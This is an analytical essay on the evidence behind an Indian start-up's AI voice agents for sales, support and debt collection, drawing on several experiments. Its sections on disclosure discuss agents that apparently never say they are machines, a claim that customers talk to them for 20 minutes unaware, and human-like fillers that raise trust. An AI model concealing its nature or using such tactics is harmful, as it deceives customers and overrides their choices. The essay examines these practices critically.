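Calling more customers usually lowers the conversion rate. A sales manager with few callers gives them the most promising customers first, so the next 14,000 are likely to be less interested than the first 1,000. If Paytm's agents kept a 45% lead while also calling these weaker prospects, they did better than the figure suggests. If the 45% came from a small campaign aimed at promising customers, the rate across all 15,000 could be much lower. Readers could tell which happened only if Paytm published separate rates for the customers it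 used to call and those it had left out.

Making more calls also means reaching more people who don't buy, which sales totals don't show. At 2% conversion, 1,000 human calls reach 980 such people, while 15,000 automated calls at 2.9% reach 14,565. Some of them may have found the call useful, but others will have found it a nuisance and may trust the company less. The client also pays for every minute of those calls, so it needs to know the cost per sale as well as the number of sales. Arrowhead has published neither figure for Paytm.

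The renewals result depends even more on reach, because the company previously had too few people to call everyone. Suppose 10,000 customers have policies about to expire. Half of those who get no call renew anyway, and 75% of those who get a call from a person do. The company has enough staff to call 4,000, so 3,000 of them renew, along with 3,000 of the other 6,000, for an overall renewal rate of 60%. AI agents then call all 10,000, and 72% renew.

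In this example, the renewal rate has risen by 20%, from 60% to 72%, although the agents are slightly less persuasive than the people they replaced. Arrowhead's figure could therefore be correct whether its agents are worse than people, equally good or better. If the company meant 20 percentage points, the rate would have risen to 80%, and the agents would have outperformed the human callers.

Chance is a minor problem here. So many customers renew that about 240 in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 72%. But the result lacks a comparison with a cheaper reminder, such as a text message or a recorded call. Some customers let a policy lapse because they forgot the date, and a reminder like that might have brought many of them back. The company could find out by texting some randomly chosen customers and having the agents call the rest.

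Even if reach explains the whole increase, the client can now call customers it could not previously afford to call. Whether reach is the explanation matters more to someone deciding where to use the agents next, because a company that already calls all its customers should expect much less benefit from the agents than one that calls four in ten.

### Trials and revenue growth

Arrowhead also claims that every client that ran a proof of concept, a small trial before full use, went on to deploy the agents. In one way this is better evidence than the sales percentages, because each client made the decision with its own money and data. If all of Arrowhead's 50 or so customers started with a trial and none dropped out, a true failure rate much above 6% would make that record unlikely.

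But a client may go ahead because the agents are cheaper, even if they sell no better. A first deployment may also be small. And a trial that goes on for months without a decision does not count as a loss, so the record would look better than it was if unenthusiastic clients tended to put off deciding instead of saying no.

The growth figures are also hard to interpret. The fivefold rise in annual recurring revenue from August to October 2025 is compatible with the fourfold rise in revenue that Inc42 reported. Recurring revenue jumps as soon as a big contract starts, because the company converts the new monthly income into a yearly figure. The money arrives later, so total revenue over the same period rises more slowly.

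Fivefold growth in two months means more than doubling each month. A company with a few small clients can do that by signing one large one, and Inc42 attributed the growth to contracts going live. If clients pay by the minute, a single busy month can also inflate the yearly figure, because they may make fewer calls in later months. The increase is good evidence that some clients began paying Arrowhead much more that autumn, but without amounts, it doesn't show how many did so or whether they continued.

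### Support calls at Kissht

The most detailed results Arrowhead has given are for support calls rather than sales calls. Its agents answer calls from users of Ring, the app of the online lender Kissht. Within two months of starting, they were handling 40% of all incoming calls and resolving about 88% of those without a person, according to Arrowhead's press release of 8 September 2026, carried by Up18 News. The agents therefore resolved about 35% of all calls and passed roughly another 5% on to staff.

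The agents handle only questions about rejected loan applications and requests about payment mandate cancellations or no objection certificates (a lender's confirmation that it has no further claim on a borrower). These two subjects must account for at least 40% of Ring's calls, unless the figure also counts calls on other subjects that an agent answers and then transfers. Kissht chose well, because it automated a large share of its calls by teaching the agents only two subjects.

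When a customer mentions the Reserve Bank, the call goes straight to a person. These customers are often threatening to complain to the bank, and Kissht has reason to be careful with them. The Reserve Bank inspected the company's lending arm and raised complaints about its recovery agents, among other problems, according to Tradejini's *OnEMI Technology Solutions (Kissht) IPO Opens 30 April* (2026), a stockbroker's summary of the prospectus. The transfer rule is sensible, but it also removes some of the angriest and longest conversations from the AI agents' results.

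The meaning of "resolved" is unclear. Suraj Shetty, Kissht's head of customer experience, described these calls as handled "without needing a human at all", which would also be true if the caller gave up and hung up. An agent cannot reverse a loan rejection, so resolving the call must often mean explaining the decision. *Karta AI Raises $3 Million* (Vardhan, 2026), an article about another Bengaluru start-up that automates bank helplines, proposes a better test: how often customers hang up with their problem solved. Kissht could approximate this by counting how many customers call again about the same problem within a week.

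The 88% is higher than the figure for at least one other financial company. Salesforce's *Sammons Financial Group gives callers on-demand account support with Agentforce* (2026) reports 60% for an insurance and retirement company whose agents take about 1,000 calls a week. Salesforce sells that software, so it too is describing its own product. The Sammons agents answer a wider range of questions about policies and cases, which probably explains much of the gap. Unlike Arrowhead, Salesforce published the number of calls.

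The benefit to customers is easiest to see in night calls. About 20% of Ring's calls come between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., and many of those callers used to wait until the next working day. If the two subjects are as common at night as during the day, the agents now immediately answer about 8% of all callers who would previously have found nobody available. As with insurance renewals, the agents can be useful here without being better than people, because the alternative was no conversation.

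Arrowhead gave Kissht a lot of attention. The two companies met daily from the start, Arrowhead's staff reviewed live conversations to find where callers got stuck, and Kissht's team dealt directly with Arrowhead's founders and engineers. A start-up with more than 50 customers cannot easily give all of them that much attention, so a new client may get weaker results at first.

The next agent is meant to do a harder job, answering questions about repayments, including failed or duplicate deductions, late fees, early repayment and how long a credit record takes to update. Arrowhead has barred this agent from working out amounts itself, with an instruction called "money facts, absolute". For example, it can read out a late fee that Kissht's system supplies, but it should not add two fees together.

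The instruction addresses a weakness of language models, which can give a wrong total in the same confident tone as a right one. But an instruction to a model is a weaker safeguard than a check in ordinary code, and Arrowhead has not said whether software compares every spoken amount with the customer's account. The instruction also applies only to this unfinished agent, so the September results do not show how well the instruction works.

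### Why the agents' calls are shorter

The agents finish calls about 30% faster than Kissht's staff, according to the release. The figure comes from Shadab, the Kissht executive who is probably also an investor in Arrowhead. Arrowhead said the staff were handling comparable queries, which rules out the most obvious explanation, that the agents took simple cancellations while people dealt with complicated repayment disputes.

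Calls on the same subject can still differ in difficulty. Suppose that before the agents arrived, 88% of these calls were routine and took a person four minutes, while the other 12% took ten, for an average of 4.7 minutes. An agent that took four minutes on the routine calls too, and handed off the rest, would appear 15% faster. The hard calls would have to last about 18 minutes each to account for the full 30%, which seems unlikely for questions like these.

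The bias is much larger if Kissht compared the agents with what its staff do now, because staff now receive the calls that the agents could not finish. If staff handled no other calls of this kind, those calls would need to average only 5.7 minutes to make an agent that takes four minutes per call look 30% faster. Kissht has not said which period it used for the comparison.

Some of the time saved may come from the way Kissht connected its systems. The agent starts each call with the customer's details loaded, so it can skip some of the usual opening questions. A human employee with the same details on screen could skip them too. To measure what the agent itself contributes, Kissht would have to give its staff the same details and randomly assign incoming calls to either the agent or an employee.

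Gupta estimated that the shorter calls save about 30% on each call that an AI agent resolves, "if the same cost per minute is assumed". The costs are unlikely to be the same. The saving would be 65% if a minute of the AI agent's time cost half as much as a minute of a person's, and zero if it cost 43% more.

Even at equal cost, the 30% applies only to the 35% of calls that the agents resolve. If those calls are of average length, Kissht's total spending on calls falls by about 11%. The calls that agents pass to a person reduce the saving further, because Kissht pays for both the agent's time and the person's.

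Shetty said that the customer experience "held steady", but neither company published a satisfaction score or a complaint rate. Kissht appears to have the data to produce one. *Earnings Presentation Q1 FY2027* (2026), from OnEMI Technology Solutions, the listed company that owns the Kissht and Ring brands, states that AI checks the quality of all the company's customer calls, compared with an industry norm of about 10%.

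That presentation also reports that the average time to answer a support call fell from about 200 seconds to under 90. The same figures had already appeared in OnEMI Technology Solutions' *Earnings Presentation Q4 FY2026 & FY2026* (2026), published on 28 May. If Arrowhead's agents started about two months before the September release, they did not cause the improvement, because it happened before they started.

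### Loan offers and late repayments

OnEMI's presentations also contain results for voice agents in sales and debt collection. They do not name the supplier, so these agents may not be Arrowhead's. The figures are still useful because OnEMI publishes them for its shareholders and Arrowhead presents OnEMI as a success.

In sales, OnEMI reported that AI assistance raised conversion by up to 10 percentage points on the page where borrowers choose a loan offer. Hundreds of users a day ask a voice agent to explain the offers. OnEMI did not give the base rate, so the relative gain is unclear. Ten points would be a 50% gain on a base rate of 20% but a 17% gain on a base rate of 60%. The borrowers who ask for an explanation may also be the ones most interested in a loan, so many of them might have chosen an offer without it.

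In debt collection, the voice agents did worse than people. OnEMI Technology Solutions uses them for loans that are one to ten days late, when many borrowers have forgotten to pay or are waiting for their salary. In May the agents achieved more than 70% of the human team's recovery rate, and by July OnEMI had raised this to more than 80%. Both figures are minimums, so the improvement could be smaller or larger than ten points.

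The true gap may also be wider than 20%. OnEMI said its call queues are now pruned automatically, which reduces wasted calls and frees its teams for complex cases. If its human callers therefore handle more difficult borrowers within the same group, their recovery rate is lower than it would be on the AI agents' list, which makes the agents look better by comparison.

At 80% of the human rate, agents have to contact 25% more borrowers to recover as much, assuming equal debts. That is a small disadvantage for software that can make many calls at once, and the software may still be cheaper, but the result is very different from a 45% lead over human callers. Selling insurance and collecting late payments require different conversations, so the collection figures do not refute Arrowhead's sales claims. They do suggest that an agent that outsells people at one client may not outperform them at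 another task. OnEMI still listed more than 1,000 telephone callers and 7,000 field agents in July.

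## Sales experiments that told customers the caller was a machine

Arrowhead claims in StartupTalky that customers can talk to its agents for up to 20 minutes without realising they are machines. This implies that the agents do not introduce themselves as machines, at least on those calls, so some of the success in Arrowhead's sales figures may depend on customers thinking that a person is calling.

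The claim is believable. A radio host in Brisbane took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had called her about property, was software, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). Experience with AI may not help much either. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a survey experiment with 4,100 people, found that frequent users of AI were no better at recognising AI voices than people with no exposure to it.

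### Loan renewals in 2019

The best-known test of disclosure in sales calls is older than today's language models. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a person or a voice chatbot. According to *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study of AI sales agents, these were customers of a financial services company, and the calls were about renewing loans.

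The experiment split customers into six groups, with about 1,000 in each if the groups were equal in size. Proficient workers called one group, inexperienced workers called another, and the chatbot called the other four. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, the chatbot told one of its groups at the beginning of the conversation that it was a machine, told another after the conversation, told a third only after they had bought, and never told the fourth.

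When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the beginning of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to about a fifth of the proficient workers' sales and about four-fifths of the inexperienced workers' sales (4 × 0.203 ≈ 0.81). A company that replaced its inexperienced workers with the chatbot would therefore have sold four times as much without the disclosure, but slightly less with it.

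Customers also ended the calls much sooner after the disclosure. Hang-ups do not explain the whole fall in purchases, because the result held when Luo and colleagues allowed for them and for customers who never answered. People who stayed on the line were curt and bought less. They rated the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same chatbot had matched the best workers in the undisclosed calls. The researchers concluded that customers were reacting to the idea of a machine rather than to its performance.

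The effect was weaker among customers with earlier experience of AI and among those who learned late that the caller was a machine. Late disclosure weakens the effect partly because customers have already heard the whole offer by then.

These results apply less directly to Arrowhead than their subject suggests. The calls were highly structured, so the chatbot had to handle only a narrow range of replies. A customer who doubted its knowledge could not easily have tested it with an unexpected question, and it would probably have failed if she had. A language model can answer such a question and perhaps change her mind, if she stays on the line long enough to ask. But a new health policy needs more explanation than a loan renewal, and customers may care more about who explains it.

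### Freight offers to truck drivers

A larger experiment, described in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), found a much smaller penalty. The researchers worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches truck drivers with loads. Its chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers, each with one of six versions of the same call, chosen at random. The study appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026, but the researchers had finished the calls by the end of 2022, so it too tested older technology.

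The calls were short, usually under a minute in the published examples. The chatbot asked whether the driver still worked a certain route, described a load and checked that his truck would be empty. If he asked about money, it said someone would discuss the price with him later. In the disclosed version, the greeting also said the caller was the company's AI customer service.

Some versions added human habits of speech, such as the interjections "well" and "mm-hmm" or the fillers "so, um" and "that, uh". The table gives approximate results for a typical driver, calculated from the estimates in Xu and colleagues' online appendix. Both columns are shares of all the drivers called.

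| Version of the call | Responded | Willing to take an order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, undisclosed | 85% | 35% |
| Plain, disclosed | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections, undisclosed | 91% | 46% |
| Fillers, undisclosed | 92% | 55% |
| Both, undisclosed | 92% | 49% |
| Both, disclosed | 87% | 50% |

Disclosure in the plain call made 11 in every 100 drivers hang up, but the number willing to take an order did not fall. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points lower to 4 points higher, which rules out a loss close to the one Luo and colleagues found. Most of the drivers who hung up probably hadn't wanted the load anyway. Among those who stayed on the line, about 49% were willing to take an order after disclosure, compared with 42% without it.

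The way the chatbot spoke mattered more than whether it disclosed that it was a machine. Fillers alone raised willingness by 20 points. When the chatbot used both fillers and interjections, disclosure reduced responses by 5.5 points, half as much as in the plain call, and again had no clear effect on willingness. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, says that the benefit of sounding human appeared similar with or without disclosure. That is right for willingness, but disclosure still significantly reduced responses to the human-sounding chatbot.

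Xu and colleagues suggest that the hesitations made drivers trust the chatbot more. Drivers told the human-sounding versions more about themselves and their trucks, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. YunYou later adopted the new way of speaking. Among 572 drivers who received calls before and after the change, willingness rose by 12 points, but this comparison had no control group, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

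The penalty was probably much smaller in the freight experiment because of what the caller was asking for. Newer technology cannot explain the difference, since both experiments used chatbots that predate current language models. A driver who says yes gains work, risks almost nothing, and will negotiate with a person before agreeing a price, whereas a borrower takes on a debt and may rely on the caller's account of its terms. A call that only finds out whether someone is interested in a policy, then passes her to a person, resembles the freight call. Arrowhead's 20-minute sales conversations are closer to the loan renewals.

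The drivers may also have been told less clearly that the caller was a machine. The Chinese phrase in the greeting literally means "intelligent customer service", and in the next sentence the chatbot called itself "the dispatcher". A busy driver could easily have missed the meaning of "intelligent".

### Newer agents that say what they are

The best recent evidence of a smaller penalty comes from text chat. From May to September 2026, Tannenbaum tested Javo, a language-model sales agent, on 20 retail and travel websites that already had staff answering customers' messages. The experiment randomly assigned visitors to Javo or the staff. Javo's greeting said it was an AI shopping assistant. Among visitors who wrote at least one message, 11.26% of those assigned to Javo bought, booked or became a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those assigned to the staff. The 95% confidence interval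 for the relative difference runs from 5% lower to 6% higher for Javo.

If disclosure had cut Javo's sales by 79.7%, Javo would have had to convert about 55% of these visitors without disclosure, five times the human staff's rate. That is hard to believe, so disclosure must have reduced sales much less in this setting than in 2019.

The disclosure's effect may still have been substantial, but the study could not measure it because every visitor assigned to Javo saw the disclosure. Website visitors who dislike bots can also ignore a chat greeting, whereas a phone call interrupts them. Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo and reports no independent statistical review. On the financial advisory sites in the wider study, Javo only explained services and booked consultations, and it did not sell any financial products.

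Most experiments with voice agents have tested other things. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a voice agent or a human recruiter. Applicants who spoke to the agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. This is strong evidence that current agents can collect detailed information in a live conversation, but job applicants have a reason to stay on the line that people receiving sales calls lack.

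Other researchers have varied how the machine sounds. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, found that chatbots persuaded customers better with statements than with questions, and better with a gentle or stern tone than with a flirtatious one. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, describes an experiment in which AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results depended on the topic and the listener.

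*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial that comes close to the missing test. A language-model agent phones 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. For half of them, it adds a sentence explaining why an AI is calling, such as that the customer can get an earlier appointment. The researchers have not posted results. The company assigned the same version to everyone it planned to call on a given day. Because the trial covered less than four weeks, a few unusually good or bad days could skew the comparison, even with 8,000 customers.

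Evidence from outside sales calls is mixed:

- Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with a voice agent and found no evidence that disclosure affected trust.
- *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that crowdfunding projects raised less when their creators disclosed that they had used AI.
- ANI's *AI Customer Service* (2026) covers a report by the AI company Upfirst on 450,000 calls to AI receptionists. Callers hung up less often when the greeting disclosed the AI. The report did not randomise the greetings, though, and businesses that write honest greetings may also run better phone lines.

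The customers in the report on receptionists had called the business themselves and wanted something from it, so they were probably more patient with a machine than people who answer an unexpected sales call.

Familiarity with AI could raise or lower the penalty for disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that people with experience of AI minded disclosure less, and far more people have such experience now, though some of it has been bad. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults in which only 13.6% trusted AI with complex service requests. In the same poll, 85% said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned the poll and stood to benefit from the second result but hardly from the first.

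The penalty has therefore probably shrunk, at least for everyday purchases. None of these recent experiments randomised disclosure in calls where a voice agent sells a loan or an insurance policy, so we don't know how much of the penalty remains there.

### How large a penalty Arrowhead's clients could absorb

A simple formula shows what is at stake for a client. If *g* is the agents' advantage in conversion rate, *d* is the share of sales lost to disclosure and *m* is how many times as many customers the agents call, their sales relative to the human team's are

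(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) × *m*

Arrowhead reports a 45% advantage. With the same number of calls (*m* = 1), that advantage disappears when 1.45 × (1 − *d*) equals 1, which is when *d* is 31%. The table also includes the fifteenfold reach that Paytm described. The 13% row corresponds to the fall in truck drivers' responses from 85% to 74%, counting every lost response as a lost sale.

| Sales lost to disclosure | Agents' sales, same number of calls | Agents' sales, 15 times the calls |
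|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.45 times human sales | 21.8 times |
| 13% | 1.26 times | 18.9 times |
| 31% | equal | 15.0 times |
| 50% | 0.73 times | 10.9 times |
| 79.7% | 0.29 times | 4.4 times |

Even if disclosure cut sales as much as it did in the 2019 experiment, the agents would make about 4.4 times as many sales as the human team. A client with a long list of customers it has never had the staff to call could therefore tell them the caller is a machine and still sell much more. But sales at a client that already calls everyone would fall to 29% of their previous level.

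This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because Paytm's figures are upper limits. It also assumes that the agents achieved the 45% without telling customers they were machines. If they already disclose this on calls for some clients, the results reported for those clients include the penalty.

The penalty also raises the number of calls needed for each sale. At a 2% conversion rate, human callers need 50 calls per sale. Agents with a 45% advantage need about 34, but the 79.7% penalty raises that to 170. The agents are then cheaper per sale only if each of their calls costs less than 29% of a human call. That may well be achievable, especially as customers end disclosed calls sooner, but it means disturbing 169 people who don't buy for each sale.

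Arrowhead's clients could test the assumed penalty by having the agent say that it is an AI at the start of a randomly chosen half of its calls and, where the law allows, leave this out of the other half. About 4,600 customers in each half would usually be enough to detect a fall from 2.9% to 2%, the point where the advantage disappears.

### Whether customers should know

The argument for concealment is that disclosure makes people misjudge a competent caller. In the 2019 experiment, the chatbot was equally competent whether or not it said it was a machine, but customers thought it knew less when it did. Some may have turned down a loan they would have been glad to have. Luo told INFORMS that chatbots also save customers trouble and can make products cheaper, because companies spend less on labour.

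The experiment counted purchases, and a purchase can leave the customer worse off. A borrower who ends the call because a machine is speaking may miss a useful loan or avoid one she could not afford. Lower labour costs help her only if the lender passes on the savings. To justify concealing the machine as a benefit to customers, a company would need to show that those who bought without knowing were satisfied months later and repaid or kept the product as often as other customers.

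Another problem with the argument is its assumption that all reluctance is a mistake. A customer who thinks the agent can't know the policy may be wrong, and a good answer could correct her. But if she doesn't want software to persuade her to borrow, she has made no factual error, and hiding that the caller is a machine overrides her choice. Luo and colleagues' evidence includes both kinds of reluctance. Customers were wrong to think the disclosed chatbot knew less, but they had better reason to doubt its empathy, since a machine can sound concerned without caring what happens to them.

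That difference matters more in finance than in many other sales. People tend to assume that a caller who sounds patient and sympathetic will not mislead them. A human caller can feel uneasy about pressing an unsuitable policy on a customer. A voice agent can use the same tone on thousands of calls, and the company can test which phrases and voices sell most, as Jia and colleagues did. A customer who thinks she is talking to a person may trust that tone more than she should.

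Most people appear to want to know when a caller is a machine. In Answering Service Care's *Protecting Trust*, nearly 80% of Americans said that companies should identify AI at the start of a call. That company sells phone answering services, and people do not always act on what they tell a survey. But if four in five buyers change their decision on learning that the caller is a machine, as the sales figures suggest, they evidently consider it important, rightly or not.

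Concealing that the caller is a machine may also preserve the prejudice that supposedly justifies concealment. If experience with AI makes customers less hostile to disclosed machines, good calls from machines that identify themselves should gradually reduce the penalty for disclosure. A customer who has an excellent call with a concealed machine doesn't learn that a machine can handle a call well, because she thinks a person helped her.

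A customer who knows that the caller is an AI may still not know the purpose of the call. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, tested an "AI-generated" label and a separate disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade. Disclosing the intent reduced the chatbot's influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping experiment, labelling products "Sponsored" did little to help people recognise that a chatbot was steering them towards those products. In a fuller introduction, an AI caller selling insurance would therefore say that it is an AI and that it is selling policies for a particular insurer.

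The human manner that worked on truck drivers complicates disclosure. A company can have its agent disclose that it is a machine and then say "um" for the rest of the call. Xu's business school presents that combination as honest, and it is more honest than not disclosing. But the hesitations serve only to make the machine seem human, and over 20 minutes they may make the customer less aware of what she heard in the first five seconds. Xu and colleagues' calls were too short to show whether that happens. On a long call, the agent could repeat the disclosure just before the customer agrees to buy.

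Luo and colleagues found that disclosing only at the end of the call preserves more sales. But late disclosure helps the customer less, because by then she has spent her time and may have described her debts or her father's illness to a machine she took for a person. She can still refuse the policy, but it is too late to decline the conversation.

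## A debt-collection experiment comparing AI and human callers

Arrowhead's agents also chase late loan repayments. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human callers doing this job over a full year at an online consumer lender in China. The AI callers collected clearly less than the human ones, and borrowers called by AI were more likely to miss later payments. These results come from the latest version of the paper, dated 30 March 2025. The debts entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022, so the AI callers predate today's language-model agents.

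### How the lender divided its borrowers

Most of the lender's customers were under 30, and most paid 24% interest, the legal maximum. The lender started phoning on the second day after a missed payment. Human callers handled each borrower's first late debt, so the comparison begins with their second.

Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of second-time debts with more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left. Human callers handled half of these from day 2. AI callers handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and human callers took over on day 6. This randomised experiment included 147,424 debts and measured the effect of four days of AI calls.

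A second comparison measured the effect of leaving a debt with AI callers. The lender left debts of 300 yuan or less with them almost permanently but passed larger ones to people by day 6. A borrower who still owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so the researchers compared repayments just below and just above the limit. About 80% of the debts just above it also started with AI callers, so this method understates the gap between AI and human callers in the first few days.

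The AI callers could recognise speech but answered from scripts. They confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and asked for payment within two hours. The software then sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven types, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and chose a response. It could also warn of late fees and a damaged credit record. The voice was easy to recognise as artificial. Human callers had templates but could depart from them, and part of their pay depended on how much they collected.

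To measure success, the researchers added up what each borrower paid towards the late debt, including late fees, and gave slightly less weight to later payments:

share collected = Σ [payment on day *t* ÷ (1 + 0.24/365)^(*t* − 2)] ÷ amount overdue on day 2

A payment of 1,000 yuan on day 32 therefore counts as about 980 yuan.

### How much less the AI callers collected

The table shows the average share collected by each day after the due date. The first two columns of results are from the randomised experiment, and the last two are for debts close to the 300-yuan limit.

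| Day | AI callers, then people from day 6 | People throughout | Small debts, AI callers throughout | Small debts, people from day 6 at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 41.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 58.1% | 65.8% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| 90 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

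By day 5, the AI callers in the randomised experiment had collected 24% less than the human callers. Once human callers took over, the gap shrank quickly from 12 percentage points to about 2 by day 10 and less than 1 by day 30, then hardly changed for the rest of the year. On the small debts that AI callers kept, the gap grew to 9 points by day 30 and was still almost 5 after a year.

The final gap of 0.7 percentage points in the randomised experiment is worth about 10 yuan on the average overdue amount of 1,523 yuan. Savings on salaries reduced the AI callers' loss to about 6 yuan. For the small debts, the difference net of salaries was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. These figures exclude the cost of recruiting, training and managing people, which would favour the AI callers, and the cost of developing the software, which would count against them.

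### Why borrowers paid people sooner

Promises account for much of the difference on the first day of calls. Among borrowers who answered, 65% promised a human caller that they would pay, while 44% promised an AI caller. Of those who promised a human, 54% paid the same day, compared with 34% of those who promised an AI. Multiplying these rates shows that about 35% of first conversations with human callers led to both a promise and a same-day payment, against 15% with AI callers. Among borrowers who made no promise, the gap was smaller, with 28% paying the same day after a human call and 22% after an AI call.

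Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, and less ashamed of breaking one. Goetze (2026) partly supports this in *AI in Debt Collection*, which found that contact with a human collector causes stronger feelings of stigma, though also more empathy. But the Chinese study did not measure shame. Borrowers also chose whether to promise, so those who promised an AI caller may have differed from those who promised a human.

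The software also misjudged some promises. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the software had labelled as promises and found no promise in 16 of them. If those borrowers paid as often as others who made no promise, about 37% of the real promises to AI callers led to a same-day payment, still well below 54%.

Human callers were also more persistent, phoning each borrower about six times on day 2, compared with just under five for the AI callers. After a borrower promised to pay, human callers typically followed up in about an hour and a half, while the AI callers took more than three and a half hours. Judging by differences among the human callers, these habits explain roughly 3 of the 8.8 points separating the two groups that day, although part of that estimate is statistically weak.

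Some of the human callers' advantage came from putting pressure on borrowers through people they knew. Callers could phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", often parents or colleagues, and by day 4 human callers had done this much more often than the software. In April 2022 the lender stopped allowing any of these calls to be made before day 5. The gap in collections by day 4 then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4.

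The researchers also suggest that AI callers were worse at holding borrowers' attention, because their first answered calls averaged 28 seconds and human calls averaged 47. But among first calls between 9 and 9:30 a.m., the AI calls were longer, at 29 seconds against 24. Even so, only 47% of borrowers promised to pay the AI callers, compared with 68% for human callers, so short conversations cannot be the whole explanation.

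### Would newer technology close the gap?

The lender upgraded its AI callers five times during the study, mainly to improve their speech recognition and understanding. It ran old and new versions side by side and assigned debts to them at random, so the researchers could measure the progress. By day 5, the fourth version had collected 3 points more than the first. But the human callers who took over on day 6 collected less, because the better software had left them harder cases, and the combined total barely changed.

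Better speech recognition closed only a small part of the gap. Every version relied on scripts, so the upgrades don't show what a language model would do. A language model could respond to an unusual excuse or work out a realistic payment date, but it may also be too accommodating. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models conceded more than human negotiators.

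OnEMI's voice agents reached more than 80% of the human recovery rate in July 2026, which also suggests that a gap remains. The Chinese lender's AI callers had collected 76% as much as human callers by day 5. The two companies may define recovery differently, and OnEMI did not randomise its borrowers, but the figures show no obvious large improvement after four years of technical progress.

In other experiments, AI agents collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the agents used a positive tone with borrowers who were slightly late and a negative tone with those who were repeatedly late. Fang, Chang and colleagues ran these two randomised trials with a loan-collection firm and reported them in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*. When instructed to use the wrong tone, the agents did so and collected less than people. A harsh tone might also break debt-collection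 rules, even when it brings in more money.

These agents did not say they were machines, whereas the Chinese lender's callers had obviously artificial voices. That difference fits the idea that borrowers feel less pressure when they know a machine is calling. But the agents in the two studies also spoke differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of knowing that the caller is a machine.

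### Missed payments in the following year

Borrowers who were first called by AI about a late debt were also more likely to miss later payments. Among them, 62.7% missed their next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of borrowers called only by people. The increase was modest, and these borrowers often paid late anyway, but it recurred every month and was still 1.3 percentage points for the twelfth payment.

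Choi and colleagues interpret this as alienation from the lender. They doubt that borrowers had merely concluded the lender was not serious, because months of human calls should have corrected that impression. But the lender usually kept borrowers in the same group when they fell behind again, so someone in the AI group who missed another payment would normally hear from an AI caller first. Borrowers might have learned, correctly, that being a few days late brought only calls from a machine. The later missed payments could also reflect repeated AI contact rather than lasting resentment of the first four days.

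This objection applies less to the original debt, which human callers handled from day 6 onward. To test whether any weak start causes a permanent loss, the researchers looked at borrowers who got their first call from a human on a weekend. They initially paid 1.5 points less than those first called on a weekday, but caught up within days. Borrowers whose first caller was inexperienced also caught up.

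But the deficits from those weak starts were much smaller than the AI callers' 12-point deficit. At the end of the year, about 6% of the AI group's largest gap remained. If the same share remained after a weekend call, the permanent loss would be about 0.1 points, far too small for this study to detect. The researchers accept that an equally ineffective human caller might cause the same lasting damage.

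The borrowers with the best credit scores showed the largest permanent loss after initial AI contact. These may be the customers a lender most wants to keep, though it might be tempted to assign them to software because they seem easy to collect from.

Making the AI voice sound more human might not solve the problem for long. Choi and colleagues suggest that if people can no longer tell AI callers from human ones, they may start to assume every caller is a machine. Human callers would then lose some of their advantage.

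### Newer agents in job interviews and online shops

Newer voice agents, based on language models, did better than people in the job-interview experiment by Jabarian and Henkel. Between March and June 2025, a firm recruiting for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one. Full interviews took 10 to 20 minutes, about as long as Arrowhead's longer sales calls. The agent said at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision.

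| Outcome, as a share of all applications | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

These figures come from the August 2025 version of the study. Jabarian and Henkel added in a September 2026 revision that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

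The agent's main advantage seems to have been consistency. Half of its interviews covered at least nine of the 14 possible topics, while the median human interview covered five. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and may have judged them more generously. But generous scoring alone would not explain why, among applicants who accepted an offer, 73% of those interviewed by the AI started work, compared with 69% of those interviewed by humans.

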